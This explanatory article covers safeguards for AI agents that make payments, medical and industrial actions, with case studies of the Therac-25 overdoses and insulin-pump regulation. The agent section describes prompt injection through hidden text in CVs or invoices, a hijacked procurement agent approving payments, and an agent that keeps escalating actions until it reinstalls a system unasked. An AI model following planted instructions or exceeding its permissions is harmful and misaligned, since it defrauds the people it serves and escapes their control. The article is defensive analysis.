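# AI models that act on money, patients and infrastructure: software guardrails, hardware limits and sector safety rules

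## Consequential actions, software guardrails and hardware-level constraints

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it carry out actions instead of only producing text. Agents now make payments, renew prescriptions and adjust industrial equipment. Much of what they do is harmless or easy to undo. A consequential action is one that can cause serious loss or injury and is hard or impossible to reverse, such as a transfer to a fraudster or a tenfold overdose. Engineers in medicine, finance and industrial control have decades of practice limiting such actions, mostly in machines far more predictable than a language model. There is still disagreement about how much of the limiting can be built into the model itself and how much has to be built into ordinary code or physical equipment.

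An AI agent can follow one mistake with a series of further actions, whereas a chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until somebody acts on it. *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom*, an April 2026 post from the United Nations University, gives the example of an agent looking for an old email. When the search fails, the agent rewrites its script and installs a missing component that the script needs. The installation causes a conflict elsewhere, and a few reasonable-looking steps later the agent is reinstalling the whole system without having asked anyone. Partly because of such risks, six cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Organisations already use agents for tasks well outside those limits.

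### How text becomes an action

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software running it picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. Generating text does not itself move money, but other software can act on text written in an agreed format. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. When the model outputs a request for one of them (a tool call), a separate program runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. The loop usually ends when the model produces an answer with no further request.

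Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives a sample request for a tool named get_weather, with San Francisco as the location and Celsius as the unit. The receiving program reads the name and inputs and runs the matching function. A request for a tool named send_payment, with a payee and an amount, would work the same way, and the bank would receive a well-formed instruction with valid credentials. A pharmacy's system would receive a prescription, and an industrial controller would receive a new target value for a pump or valve.

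The software around the model, which developers call scaffolding, is often quite simple. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* that an agent confined to the internet can still affect the physical world by hiring people and ordering goods for delivery. The model only outputs requests for such actions, and another program carries them out. This matters for safety because whoever writes that program can put a check in it.

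### Why the same request can produce different actions

The most familiar cause of variation is sampling. The software usually picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

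In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports 80 different answers from one model that was sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed.

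The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that token. So a user's answer can depend on how busy the server was. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies the same main cause and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program.

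Thinking Machines removed the variation by fixing the order of the additions, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the deterministic version took 42 seconds to do work that the ordinary version did in 26.

A repeatable model can still be wrong, though. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish repeatability from correctness in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it (reasoning models offer no such setting). Their score for outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four out of five score 0.36, and five failures out of five also score 1, because the outcome is the same every time. Scores were low across all the models, including those from 2026, and smaller models often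 did as well as larger ones or better. In simulated customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules.

Even when the arithmetic is fixed, the inputs can still vary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list changes in context and surroundings among the reasons identical-looking prompts can lead to different actions. An agent paying invoices on Tuesday has a different inbox and account balance than it had on Monday. Wording matters too. Rabanser and colleagues found that models coped well when a tool failed, but many had trouble with a harmless paraphrase of the request.

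### Prompt injection

Agents read material that strangers wrote, such as emails, web pages and invoices. Prompt injection is text planted in such material that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. The clearest account of why it works is David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

SQL injection is an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the input can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next from all of them. In David C's example, a job applicant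 hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve the application. An invoice could hide new bank details in white type in the same way.

Developers can train models to give priority to the developer's instructions, mark outside text as data, or filter out known attack phrases. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't create the missing boundary between instructions and data, and attackers can keep rephrasing. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away entirely, and recommends deterministic safeguards, outside the language model, that limit what the system can do after an attack has worked. One simple safeguard is to give a model that reads a party's text no more privileges than that party has. An agent that reads suppliers' emails would then have no access to the payment tool. The rule is sound, but it makes the agent much less useful.

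### One payment and one valve

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and the company wants to cap each payment at $5,000. The company can choose from three kinds of safeguard.

A model guardrail is a safeguard that depends on a model behaving well. It could be the model's safety training, a sentence in the prompt stating the $5,000 rule, or a second model that screens each request. An independent software limit is a fixed rule in ordinary code that the model cannot alter and that blocks an action whatever the model outputs. Here the payment program compares the amount with 5,000 and refuses anything larger, and no wording in an invoice can change the comparison. A hardware-level constraint is a physical device, or the absence of a physical connection, that makes an action impossible. Few such constraints fit naturally into payments. The company could keep the cryptographic key that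 authorises transfers on a separate device with a button, so that no money moves until somebody presses it. Or it could run the agent on a computer with no connection to the bank and have a clerk carry the payment list across. A prepaid account holding $10,000 is still a software limit, because the balance is an entry in the bank's software.

In February 2021, somebody used the control software of a US water treatment plant to raise the dose of sodium hydroxide (lye), a caustic chemical, added to drinking water. Staff noticed at once and reversed the change before it affected the water, according to *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The FBI could not confirm that a targeted intrusion was behind the change. No AI was involved, but an agent connected to the same software could send the same command.

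A model guardrail on this valve would be an instruction never to exceed a stated dose. An independent software limit would be a line in the controller's program that rejects any target above the maximum. CISA recommended physical equipment that prevents danger even when an attacker has taken over the control system, such as a small chemical pump, a small reservoir, gearing on the valves and pressure switches. A small enough pump cannot deliver ten times the dose, even if commanded to. Process plants use a more elaborate version called a safety instrumented system, which has separate sensors, logic and valves that shut the plant down when a limit is crossed.

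Official advice mixes these types of safeguard. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list both a second agent that checks tasks against policy and constraints that agents cannot override, without ranking them. United Nations University prefers blocking actions from outside the model to prompting the model to ask before acting, because a long chain of actions can dilute or override an instruction.

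### What "hardware" means here

People who ask for limits "in hardware" usually want limits that are independent of the model, give the same result for the same input, and can be changed only by someone with physical access. Real safeguards combine these properties in different ways.

| Limit | Independent of the model? | Same verdict every time? | Out of reach of remote changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
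| Instruction in the prompt | No | No | No |
| Second model that screens requests | Partly: one text may fool both | Only with deterministic serving and identical input | No |
| Payment cap in the bank's code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dose limit in a networked controller | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small pump | Yes | Yes, apart from wear | Yes |

The networked controller is the case most likely to mislead, because people call it hardware, yet anyone with the right password may be able to change its limit remotely. It is therefore an independent software limit. The payment cap has the same weakness, since an agent with administrator rights could raise its own cap. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems and never reviews the permissions. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow,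 gains the agent's privileges and approves payments, while the logs look legitimate throughout. The attacker could also have raised any payment cap that the agent's account could edit.

Physical limits act on quantities that a device can respond to directly, such as pressure, current, dose, temperature and position. A relief valve opens when the force on its spring passes a set point, a fuse melts at a certain current, and a reservoir holds only a fixed volume of drug. A device cannot respond directly to whether a payment is owed, because that depends on a contract, on whether the goods arrived and on whether the invoice is genuine. A $4,000 transfer passes through the same wires whether the recipient is a real supplier or an impostor.

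Ordinary code can do somewhat more, since it can check that the payee is on an approved list and that the invoice matches an order and a delivery record. It cannot check that the records are true. Even in the water plant, the physical limit covers only part of the risk, because a small pump prevents too much lye from being added but does not stop a command to add none.

### Human approval

Human approval is a fourth safeguard, for questions that neither hardware nor software can settle. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want it before any high-impact action, and say the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need it. Software that blocks a payment until a person approves it is a much stronger safeguard than a model instructed to ask.

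The weakness of requiring human approval is that people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission to act. They rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, so they were not simply agreeable.

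Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A model guardrail, a classifier that screens each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught 6 that the classifier let through, so giving both the testers and the classifier a veto would have raised the total to 943.

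These figures call for some caution because Anthropic published them to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers worked in a mock environment where they had nothing of their own at stake. An accountant looking at a single large transfer would probably do better than the testers did. The classifier is not a hard limit either. It missed 11% of these commands and 7% of a set of attacks built to defeat it, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

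Speed and volume make human review even harder. At ten seconds each, 50,000 approvals take about 139 hours, more than 17 people can complete in an eight-hour day. The water plant's operators succeeded because they had to notice only one visible change and had enough time to reverse it.

### How many errors, and how many tests

High volume also makes errors a regular event, even when the error rate is small. Suppose an agent takes 50,000 actions a day and gets 1 in 10,000 of them wrong. It will make five errors a day on average, or about 1,800 a year. If the errors are independent, fewer than one day in a hundred will pass without any. Jobs that take several steps go wrong more often because, as Toner and colleagues note, every step is another chance to fail. If each payment takes ten steps, with the same error rate at each step, about 1 payment in 1,000 goes wrong, or about 50 a day out of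 50,000.

Showing that an agent is even this good takes a lot of testing. Let p be its true failure rate. The chance that one trial passes is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence np ≈ 3, and the bound is

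p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 trials (3 × 10,000) without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails no more than 1 time in 10,000. If one trial fails, the tester needs roughly 47,000. An agent that passes may still make five wrong payments a day if it handles 50,000, because the test does not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

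The rule of three is a useful check on tests in which no attack succeeds. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester that Anthropic hired, made 720 prompt-injection attempts on each of several Claude models with the classifier on, and none succeeded. By the rule, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4%. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so they were hardly independent. If we count only the scenarios, the upper bound is about 4%. Attackers also look for an attempt that works and then reuse it, rather than drawing attempts at random from a tester's list. A new version of the model needs new trials, because the old ones measured a different system.

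A limit outside the model needs much less of this. CISA recommends physical controls partly because a small water utility with little security expertise can work out its own worst case, mostly from the pump's maximum flow and the size of the tank. A tester can check a $5,000 payment cap by trying payments of $5,000 and $5,001 and reading the few lines of code that enforce it. Choosing the right quantity to cap takes more thought. With a limit of $5,000 per payment, five mistakes a day cost at most $25,000, but an agent under an attacker's control could send 50,000 payments of $4,999 each, close to $250 million, without breaking the rule, and only a cap on the daily total would stop it.

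## The Therac-25 radiation accidents, 1985–1987

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Earlier models had hardware that blocked dangerous settings, but the maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left much of that protection to software in the Therac-25. Nobody investigated the accidents officially. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the fullest account. Leveson and Turner worked from lawsuits, letters and regulators' memos, and could learn little about how AECL had developed the software.

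### What the software replaced

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. For shallow tumours, a low-current electron beam went straight into the patient, and magnets spread it out. For deeper tumours, the beam hit a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. The basic danger was therefore that the beam could run at the X-ray current with no filter in its path.

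A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. Its third position had a mirror and a light, which operators used to line up the patient while the beam was off.

AECL had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Both were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they could run without it. They kept their hardware interlocks (mechanisms that prevent an operation unless a safe condition holds). AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. One programmer wrote the software for its 32K computer over several years, reusing parts of the earlier programs.

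AECL carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the failures that could cause it. It left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number. If these were probabilities per treatment, then by the rule of three AECL would have needed about 300 billion treatments without an error to support the first and 750 million to support the second. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book, that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, which is far too few to support either figure.

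### The six overdoses

A single treatment typically delivers about 200 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it, though a small area of the body can tolerate more. The table gives the estimates Leveson and Turner collected.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
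| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Possibly the counter |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Skin ulcer, surgery, minor disability | Unknown |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months | Editing |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Brain damage; died after three weeks | Editing |
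| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April from complications | Counter |

In the first Tyler accident, the doctors had prescribed 180 rads of electrons. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". She pressed the return key a few times to accept the other values, the screen showed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of 202. The reading was low because the intense radiation had saturated the sensors. The operator couldn't see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the patient, who was getting up to find help, felt a second shock.

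Her response was normal. Operators could restart the machine five times with a single key before it required a full reset, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. She had also been taught that an overdose was virtually impossible. Claude Code users show a milder form of the same habit when they tire of approval requests.

### The editing fault

The program ran several tasks side by side, and they passed information to each other through shared variables. One task stored the chosen mode and energy in a variable two bytes long. A second task used one byte to position the turntable, and a third, the data-entry routine, used the other byte to look up the beam settings. Leveson and Turner reconstruct what happened at Tyler from AECL's description:

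1. The operator enters "x" and moves the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The program marks data entry as complete.
2. The data-entry routine looks up the settings for an X-ray beam and starts to set the bending magnets, which takes about 8 seconds.
3. During this time a delay routine runs once for each magnet and should detect any edits. It checks for them only while a certain flag is on, but it turns the flag off at the end of its first run. After that it misses every edit.
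4. The operator changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line before the 8 seconds are up. The turntable moves to the electron position.
5. The magnets finish. Since data entry is already marked as complete, the program goes on to the next phase and never looks up the beam settings again.

The beam was then set for X-rays while the turntable was in position for electrons. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and apparently no part of the program compared the beam settings with the turntable position.

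The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, discovered this after the second accident by working with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. Four days after the accident, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape its contacts open, a crude hardware constraint meant as a temporary fix. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, found the letter inadequate because it did not describe the defect or the danger.

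### The counter fault

The second Yakima accident happened after an operator put the turntable in the mirror position to line up a patient. Before each treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times while it waited for other parts of the machine, adding 1 to a variable called Class3 each time. The program checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero.

Class3 was one byte long, so it could hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 took it back to 0:

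255 + 1 = 256 = 2⁸, which one byte stores as 0

The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator happened to give the "set" command during one of those passes, and the program turned on the full beam with the mirror in its path and neither the target nor the filter in place. The screen showed no dose, the machine paused, and the operator pressed "P". The patient had been prescribed a total of 86 rads.

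AECL corrected this by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass. Both faults were easy to correct once found, but each occurred only if the operator acted within a very short window of time. Ed Miller of the FDA thought testing was unlikely to find every error of this kind, and concluded that designers had to prevent such errors from causing catastrophic results.

### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

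The Therac-20 had the same editing fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiotherapy centre, had noticed that fuses and breakers on its Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, then stopped tripping for months. After hearing about Tyler, he experimented and found that certain unusual editing sequences caused the failures. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam's scanning and prevented the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner describe the fault on that machine as just a nuisance.

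This comparison is close to a controlled experiment, but it covers only the editing fault. There is no evidence about whether the Therac-20 had a similar counter fault. The comparison also shows that hardware protection can hide the underlying fault, so anyone who relies on an interlock should find out why it trips. The fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired its Therac-20, but nobody traced the cause until Therac-25 overdoses had killed patients.

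### Warnings that AECL missed

After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a fault in one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, but they redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient at Yakima developed a strange striped burn that December, this claim was one reason the staff there did not believe the patient had been overdosed. AECL wrote to them that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. According to Hager, AECL staff told him much the same after the first Tyler accident, although the company knew about Hamilton and a patient in Georgia had sued it months earlier.

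Hospitals did not have to report accidents at the time. A US General Accounting Office study found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. Users of the machine mostly learned about the accidents from each other.

AECL also turned down requests for a hardware check on the turntable's position. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended adding a potentiometer to verify the position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent interlock in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January. Such an interlock would probably have prevented the 1987 accident, in which the turntable was in a position where no beam should come on. It might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in a permitted position but the beam was wrong.

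### The corrective plan

AECL submitted its first corrective plan in June 1986, and the plan went through five revisions in 13 months. After the second Yakima accident the FDA concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. In February 1987 it had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine, and this advice stood until August. The final plan, as Leveson and Turner list it, had more than 20 software changes and several pieces of hardware:

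- a circuit, independent of the software, that shuts the beam off after a single pulse of dangerous strength
- a potentiometer that shows operators the turntable's exact position
- an interlock that ensures the target and filter are in place for X-ray treatment
- a foot switch that the operator must hold down while certain parts of the machine move

The first of these is the most general because it responds to the radiation itself, whatever caused it. The old system needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds and was far too slow in the Tyler accidents.

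In a later safety analysis, an outside consultant inspected the code for the most dangerous functions, and AECL used his findings to decide where hardware was necessary. He found no path to an error in the code for beam scanning and energy selection, but it was too complex for him to be confident in it, so AECL fitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer. He judged the code for three other functions, including beam shut-off, to be straightforward, and AECL added no further interlocks for them. Leveson and Turner doubt that any code in such a program was straightforward. Hardware needs checking too. In one version of the plan, the FDA found that AECL had confused the "high" and "low" signals in its description of the turntable interlock.

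### Software in place of interlocks since then

Leveson and Turner warned in 1993 that software was replacing hardware backups and interlocks in commercial aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapon systems, and that software often controlled those that remained. They advised engineers not to remove standard interlocks when adding computer control. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), a retrospective 30 years after the accidents, found that replacing interlocks with software was still common and that medical device regulation was still weak on prevention. Similar accidents had also continued. In Panama in 2001, 28 radiotherapy patients received overdoses and five died, according to teaching notes by Saltzer (1996, updated until 2002).

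Leveson also thinks engineers still trust calculated probabilities too much. In every software accident she had investigated or read about, somebody had used such a calculation to argue that the accident could not happen. She prefers the approach of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and excludes predicted probabilities. The navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and had lost no SUBSAFE submarine by 2017. This record does not show which part of the programme was responsible.

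### How far the comparison with AI holds

Writers on AI often cite the Therac-25. World Health Expo's *The deadly case of the Therac-25* treats it as a warning about "black box" medical AI, because users could not see how the software worked. That was mainly because AECL refused to release it. The program was small and deterministic, so the same keystrokes at the same speed produced the same fault, and engineers could find and rewrite the faulty lines. A language model has no such lines to correct, and its output can vary even when the input does not. If years of use did not reveal the faults in a 32K program, testing is even less likely to reveal every dangerous behaviour of a language model, so the case for protection outside the model is, if anything, stronger.

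However, the program was poor even by the standards of its day, with little documentation and hardly any testing of its separate parts, so its failure does not show that careful software limits fail. The checks that failed were fixed rules in ordinary code, like a bank's payment cap, but they were part of the same program as the functions they were meant to check and used the same variables. A cap that runs in a separate system does not have this weakness.

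Interlocks also suited this machine because a circuit can detect a radiation overdose, though no circuit in the final plan could have detected that a doctor had prescribed the wrong dose. This is a serious limitation, since Leveson finds that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, meaning that the program did what its designers specified but they had specified the wrong thing.

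Leveson and Turner list the missing hardware as one of several causes, along with overconfidence in the software, poor programming practice, unrealistic risk assessments and AECL's failure to follow up reports. They also criticise the reuse of old code, because a program that was harmless in one machine can be lethal in another. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI and concludes that model design alone cannot make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on the people and institutions around it. Better reporting might have saved at least one Therac-25 patient without any new hardware. If AECL had told Hager about Hamilton and the Georgia lawsuit in March 1986, he would have had good reason to keep the machine out of service, and the hospital might not have used it on its second victim three weeks later.

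## Automated insulin delivery and the approval of medical devices

Automated insulin delivery is a treatment for diabetes in which software adjusts a patient's insulin every few minutes without anyone approving each dose. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it every day. Too much can make a person unconscious within hours or kill them, and too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood that can also be fatal. The FDA has allowed several of these systems onto the US market, and its conditions are among the clearest examples of what a regulator requires before software may act on patients by itself.

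### How the controller chooses a dose

A sensor on the skin measures glucose, controller software predicts where the level is heading, and a pump pushes insulin through a small tube under the skin. The system then measures again, so this is closed-loop control. A July comparison by ADCES (2026), a US association of diabetes educators, covers five such systems, all of which adjust insulin every five minutes. Users still have to enter their meals.

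One of the five is Control-IQ, which runs on the t:slim X2 pump. In a user guide for an earlier version, its maker, Tandem Diabetes Care, sets out how it responds to the glucose level it predicts 30 minutes ahead:

| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Response |
|---|---|
| 70 or below | Stops background insulin |
| Between 70 and 112.5 | Reduces background insulin |
| Between 112.5 and 160 | Keeps to the patient's preset rate |
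| 160 or above | Increases background insulin, up to a calculated maximum |
| 180 or above | Can also give an extra dose, called a correction bolus |

The controller calculates a correction dose from the gap between predicted glucose and a target of 110 mg/dL, then delivers 60% of it, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL and the controller predicts 230 mg/dL. If no earlier insulin is still active, the full correction is (230 − 110) / 40 = 3 units, and the pump delivers 1.8 units.

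### Where the limits sit

An automatic correction cannot exceed 6 units. The pump gives at most one correction an hour, and none within an hour of a dose the patient has chosen. The maximum background rate depends on the patient's settings, recent daily insulin use and the amount of insulin still active in the body. These limits do not stop patients from giving themselves more insulin.

These limits are fixed rules in ordinary code, stored on the pump as firmware, whereas an earlier version of the algorithm ran on a mobile phone. The Omnipod 5, a rival system, also runs its algorithm on the pump (FDA, 2025). Firmware keeps working if the patient's phone crashes, but it is not a hardware limit, because the manufacturer can replace it with an update. Control-IQ also contains both the dose calculation and the 6-unit cap, so one programming error could affect both, as happened with the checks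 in the Therac-25.

The physical limits are much looser. A t:slim X2 holds up to 300 units, according to the sensor maker Dexcom. Tandem's guide allows for patients who use 10 to 100 units a day. A full pump therefore holds 3 to 30 days' supply, and delivering it all at once could be fatal. A small tank was a good safeguard for the water plant, but a pump that held only a harmless amount of insulin would need constant refilling.

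A safe failure state is also hard to define for an insulin pump. The Therac-25 was safe with its beam off, but a patient whose pump stops has no long-acting insulin to fall back on and can develop ketoacidosis. After 20 minutes without sensor data, Control-IQ therefore returns to the preset background rate, which is a reasonable guess at what the patient needs. Another system, the iLet, has no preset rate. Without sensor data, it keeps dosing for up to 72 hours if the patient enters finger-prick readings, then stops delivering insulin until the sensor is working again.

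### The pivotal trial

The main evidence for Control-IQ came from a trial by Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019), *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. At seven US university centres, the researchers randomly assigned 168 patients aged 14 to 71 to Control-IQ (112 patients) or to a sensor and a pump that patients adjusted themselves (56). The patients knew which treatment they had. The main outcome was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

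That share rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or 2.6 hours a day. Patients on Control-IQ also spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70, so the improvement did not come from giving more insulin and accepting more lows.

No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning glucose so low that they needed someone's help. The closed-loop group had 17 adverse events and the control group had 2. Most of the 17 were episodes of high glucose after the tube or needle that carries insulin into the body failed, and one of these led to ketoacidosis. Brown and colleagues suspect that stricter reporting rules for the experimental pump explain much of the difference in adverse events.

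The trial also revealed a software error that, in some circumstances, stopped insulin for up to several hours or caused a wrong dose when delivery restarted. The researchers switched off automatic control for the 33 affected patients for up to four weeks, until the patients could install an update at home over the web. Nobody suffered serious harm, partly because the pump still worked as an ordinary pump in the meantime.

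The Control-IQ trial recorded no severe hypoglycaemia in the closed-loop group, but it was too small to show that the risk was low. The controller made about five million adjustments over 20,571 days of follow-up. These adjustments were not independent, since one patient's error can persist for hours, so patient-years are a better measure of the sample size. The group contributed about 56 patient-years, and by the rule of three the true rate could have been as high as 3/56, or about 5 cases per 100 patient-years. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* (2025), a later trial of older systems from another manufacturer, recorded 1.82 cases per 100 patient-years with automated delivery, a rate that the Control-IQ trial could not rule out.

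Recent studies consistently find that automated insulin delivery increases the time patients spend in their target glucose range. A 2025 analysis of seven Control-IQ trials, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, found a gain of 11.75 percentage points in time in range, but no significant reduction in low glucose during the day. For type 2 diabetes, Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten trials with 786 patients and found a gain of 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. Rare harms are still hard to measure. In a trial of the iLet in young people, reviewed in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents*, 3 of 112 patients on the device had severe hypoglycaemia, compared with 1 of 53 on standard care,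 which is too few to show which treatment is safer.

### Wrong readings within the limits

A dose limit does not help much when the sensor is wrong. Suppose the patient in the earlier example has a steady true glucose level of 110 mg/dL, but a faulty sensor leads the controller to predict 230. The pump gives 1.8 units, which is well under the cap of 6 but enough to lower glucose by 72, to a dangerously low 38. Tandem warns of this kind of error in patients who take hydroxyurea, a drug for cancer and sickle cell disease that makes the sensor read too high.

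On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction for some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors after internal tests showed they could give falsely low readings. HealthDay reported that the problem affected about 3 million sensors. Abbott had told the FDA of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault by 14 November. About 60 of those injuries, and none of the deaths, were in the United States. By 7 January 2026, the count was 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. In February, the agency put the recall in its most serious class.

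The FDA's notice describes the danger as coming from people's own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin because the reading looks low. It mentions no case involving an automated pump. But four of the five systems in the ADCES comparison work with the Libre 3 Plus, and a controller that received the same false reading would also cut the patient's insulin, which a limit on the maximum dose would not prevent.

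Some systems partly guard against a stuck sensor reading. The Omnipod 5 prompts the user to do a finger-prick test after it has suspended insulin for a long time, which would catch a reading stuck at 60 but might miss one stuck at 100. A finger-prick test is a good check because it does not depend on the sensor, but people who trust the sensor rarely do one. Patients on Control-IQ in the 2019 trial did about one every five days. A second sensor would also help, unless it came from the same faulty batch.

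### The FDA's rules for sensors, controllers and pumps

The FDA regulates the three parts as separate devices so that a patient can combine products from different companies. By law, a new type of device starts in class III, the strictest, unless the FDA reclassifies it. The agency put Control-IQ in class II in December 2019, with "special controls" that apply to every later device of the same type. Other companies can then use the quicker 510(k) route by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The route is in regular use. In February 2026, the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) cleared a Medtronic algorithm, which is software with no hardware of its own.

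The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) contains the special controls. Among other things, a manufacturer must:

- provide clinical data for every use it claims, and for each type of insulin unless it can justify leaving one out
- show in a human factors study that ordinary users can operate the device safely
- show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump
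- accept readings only from sensors, and send commands only to pumps, that the FDA has cleared for this purpose, unless the agency agrees to an alternative
- keep a record of commands, alarms and malfunctions

The FDA can also require manufacturers to collect data after launch to look for rare adverse events, which is sensible because one trial can reveal little about them. The controls set no maximum dose and leave the manufacturer to identify the hazards, choose the limits and prove that the limits work. A rule about approved sensors can do little about a fault like Abbott's, which arose in manufacturing.

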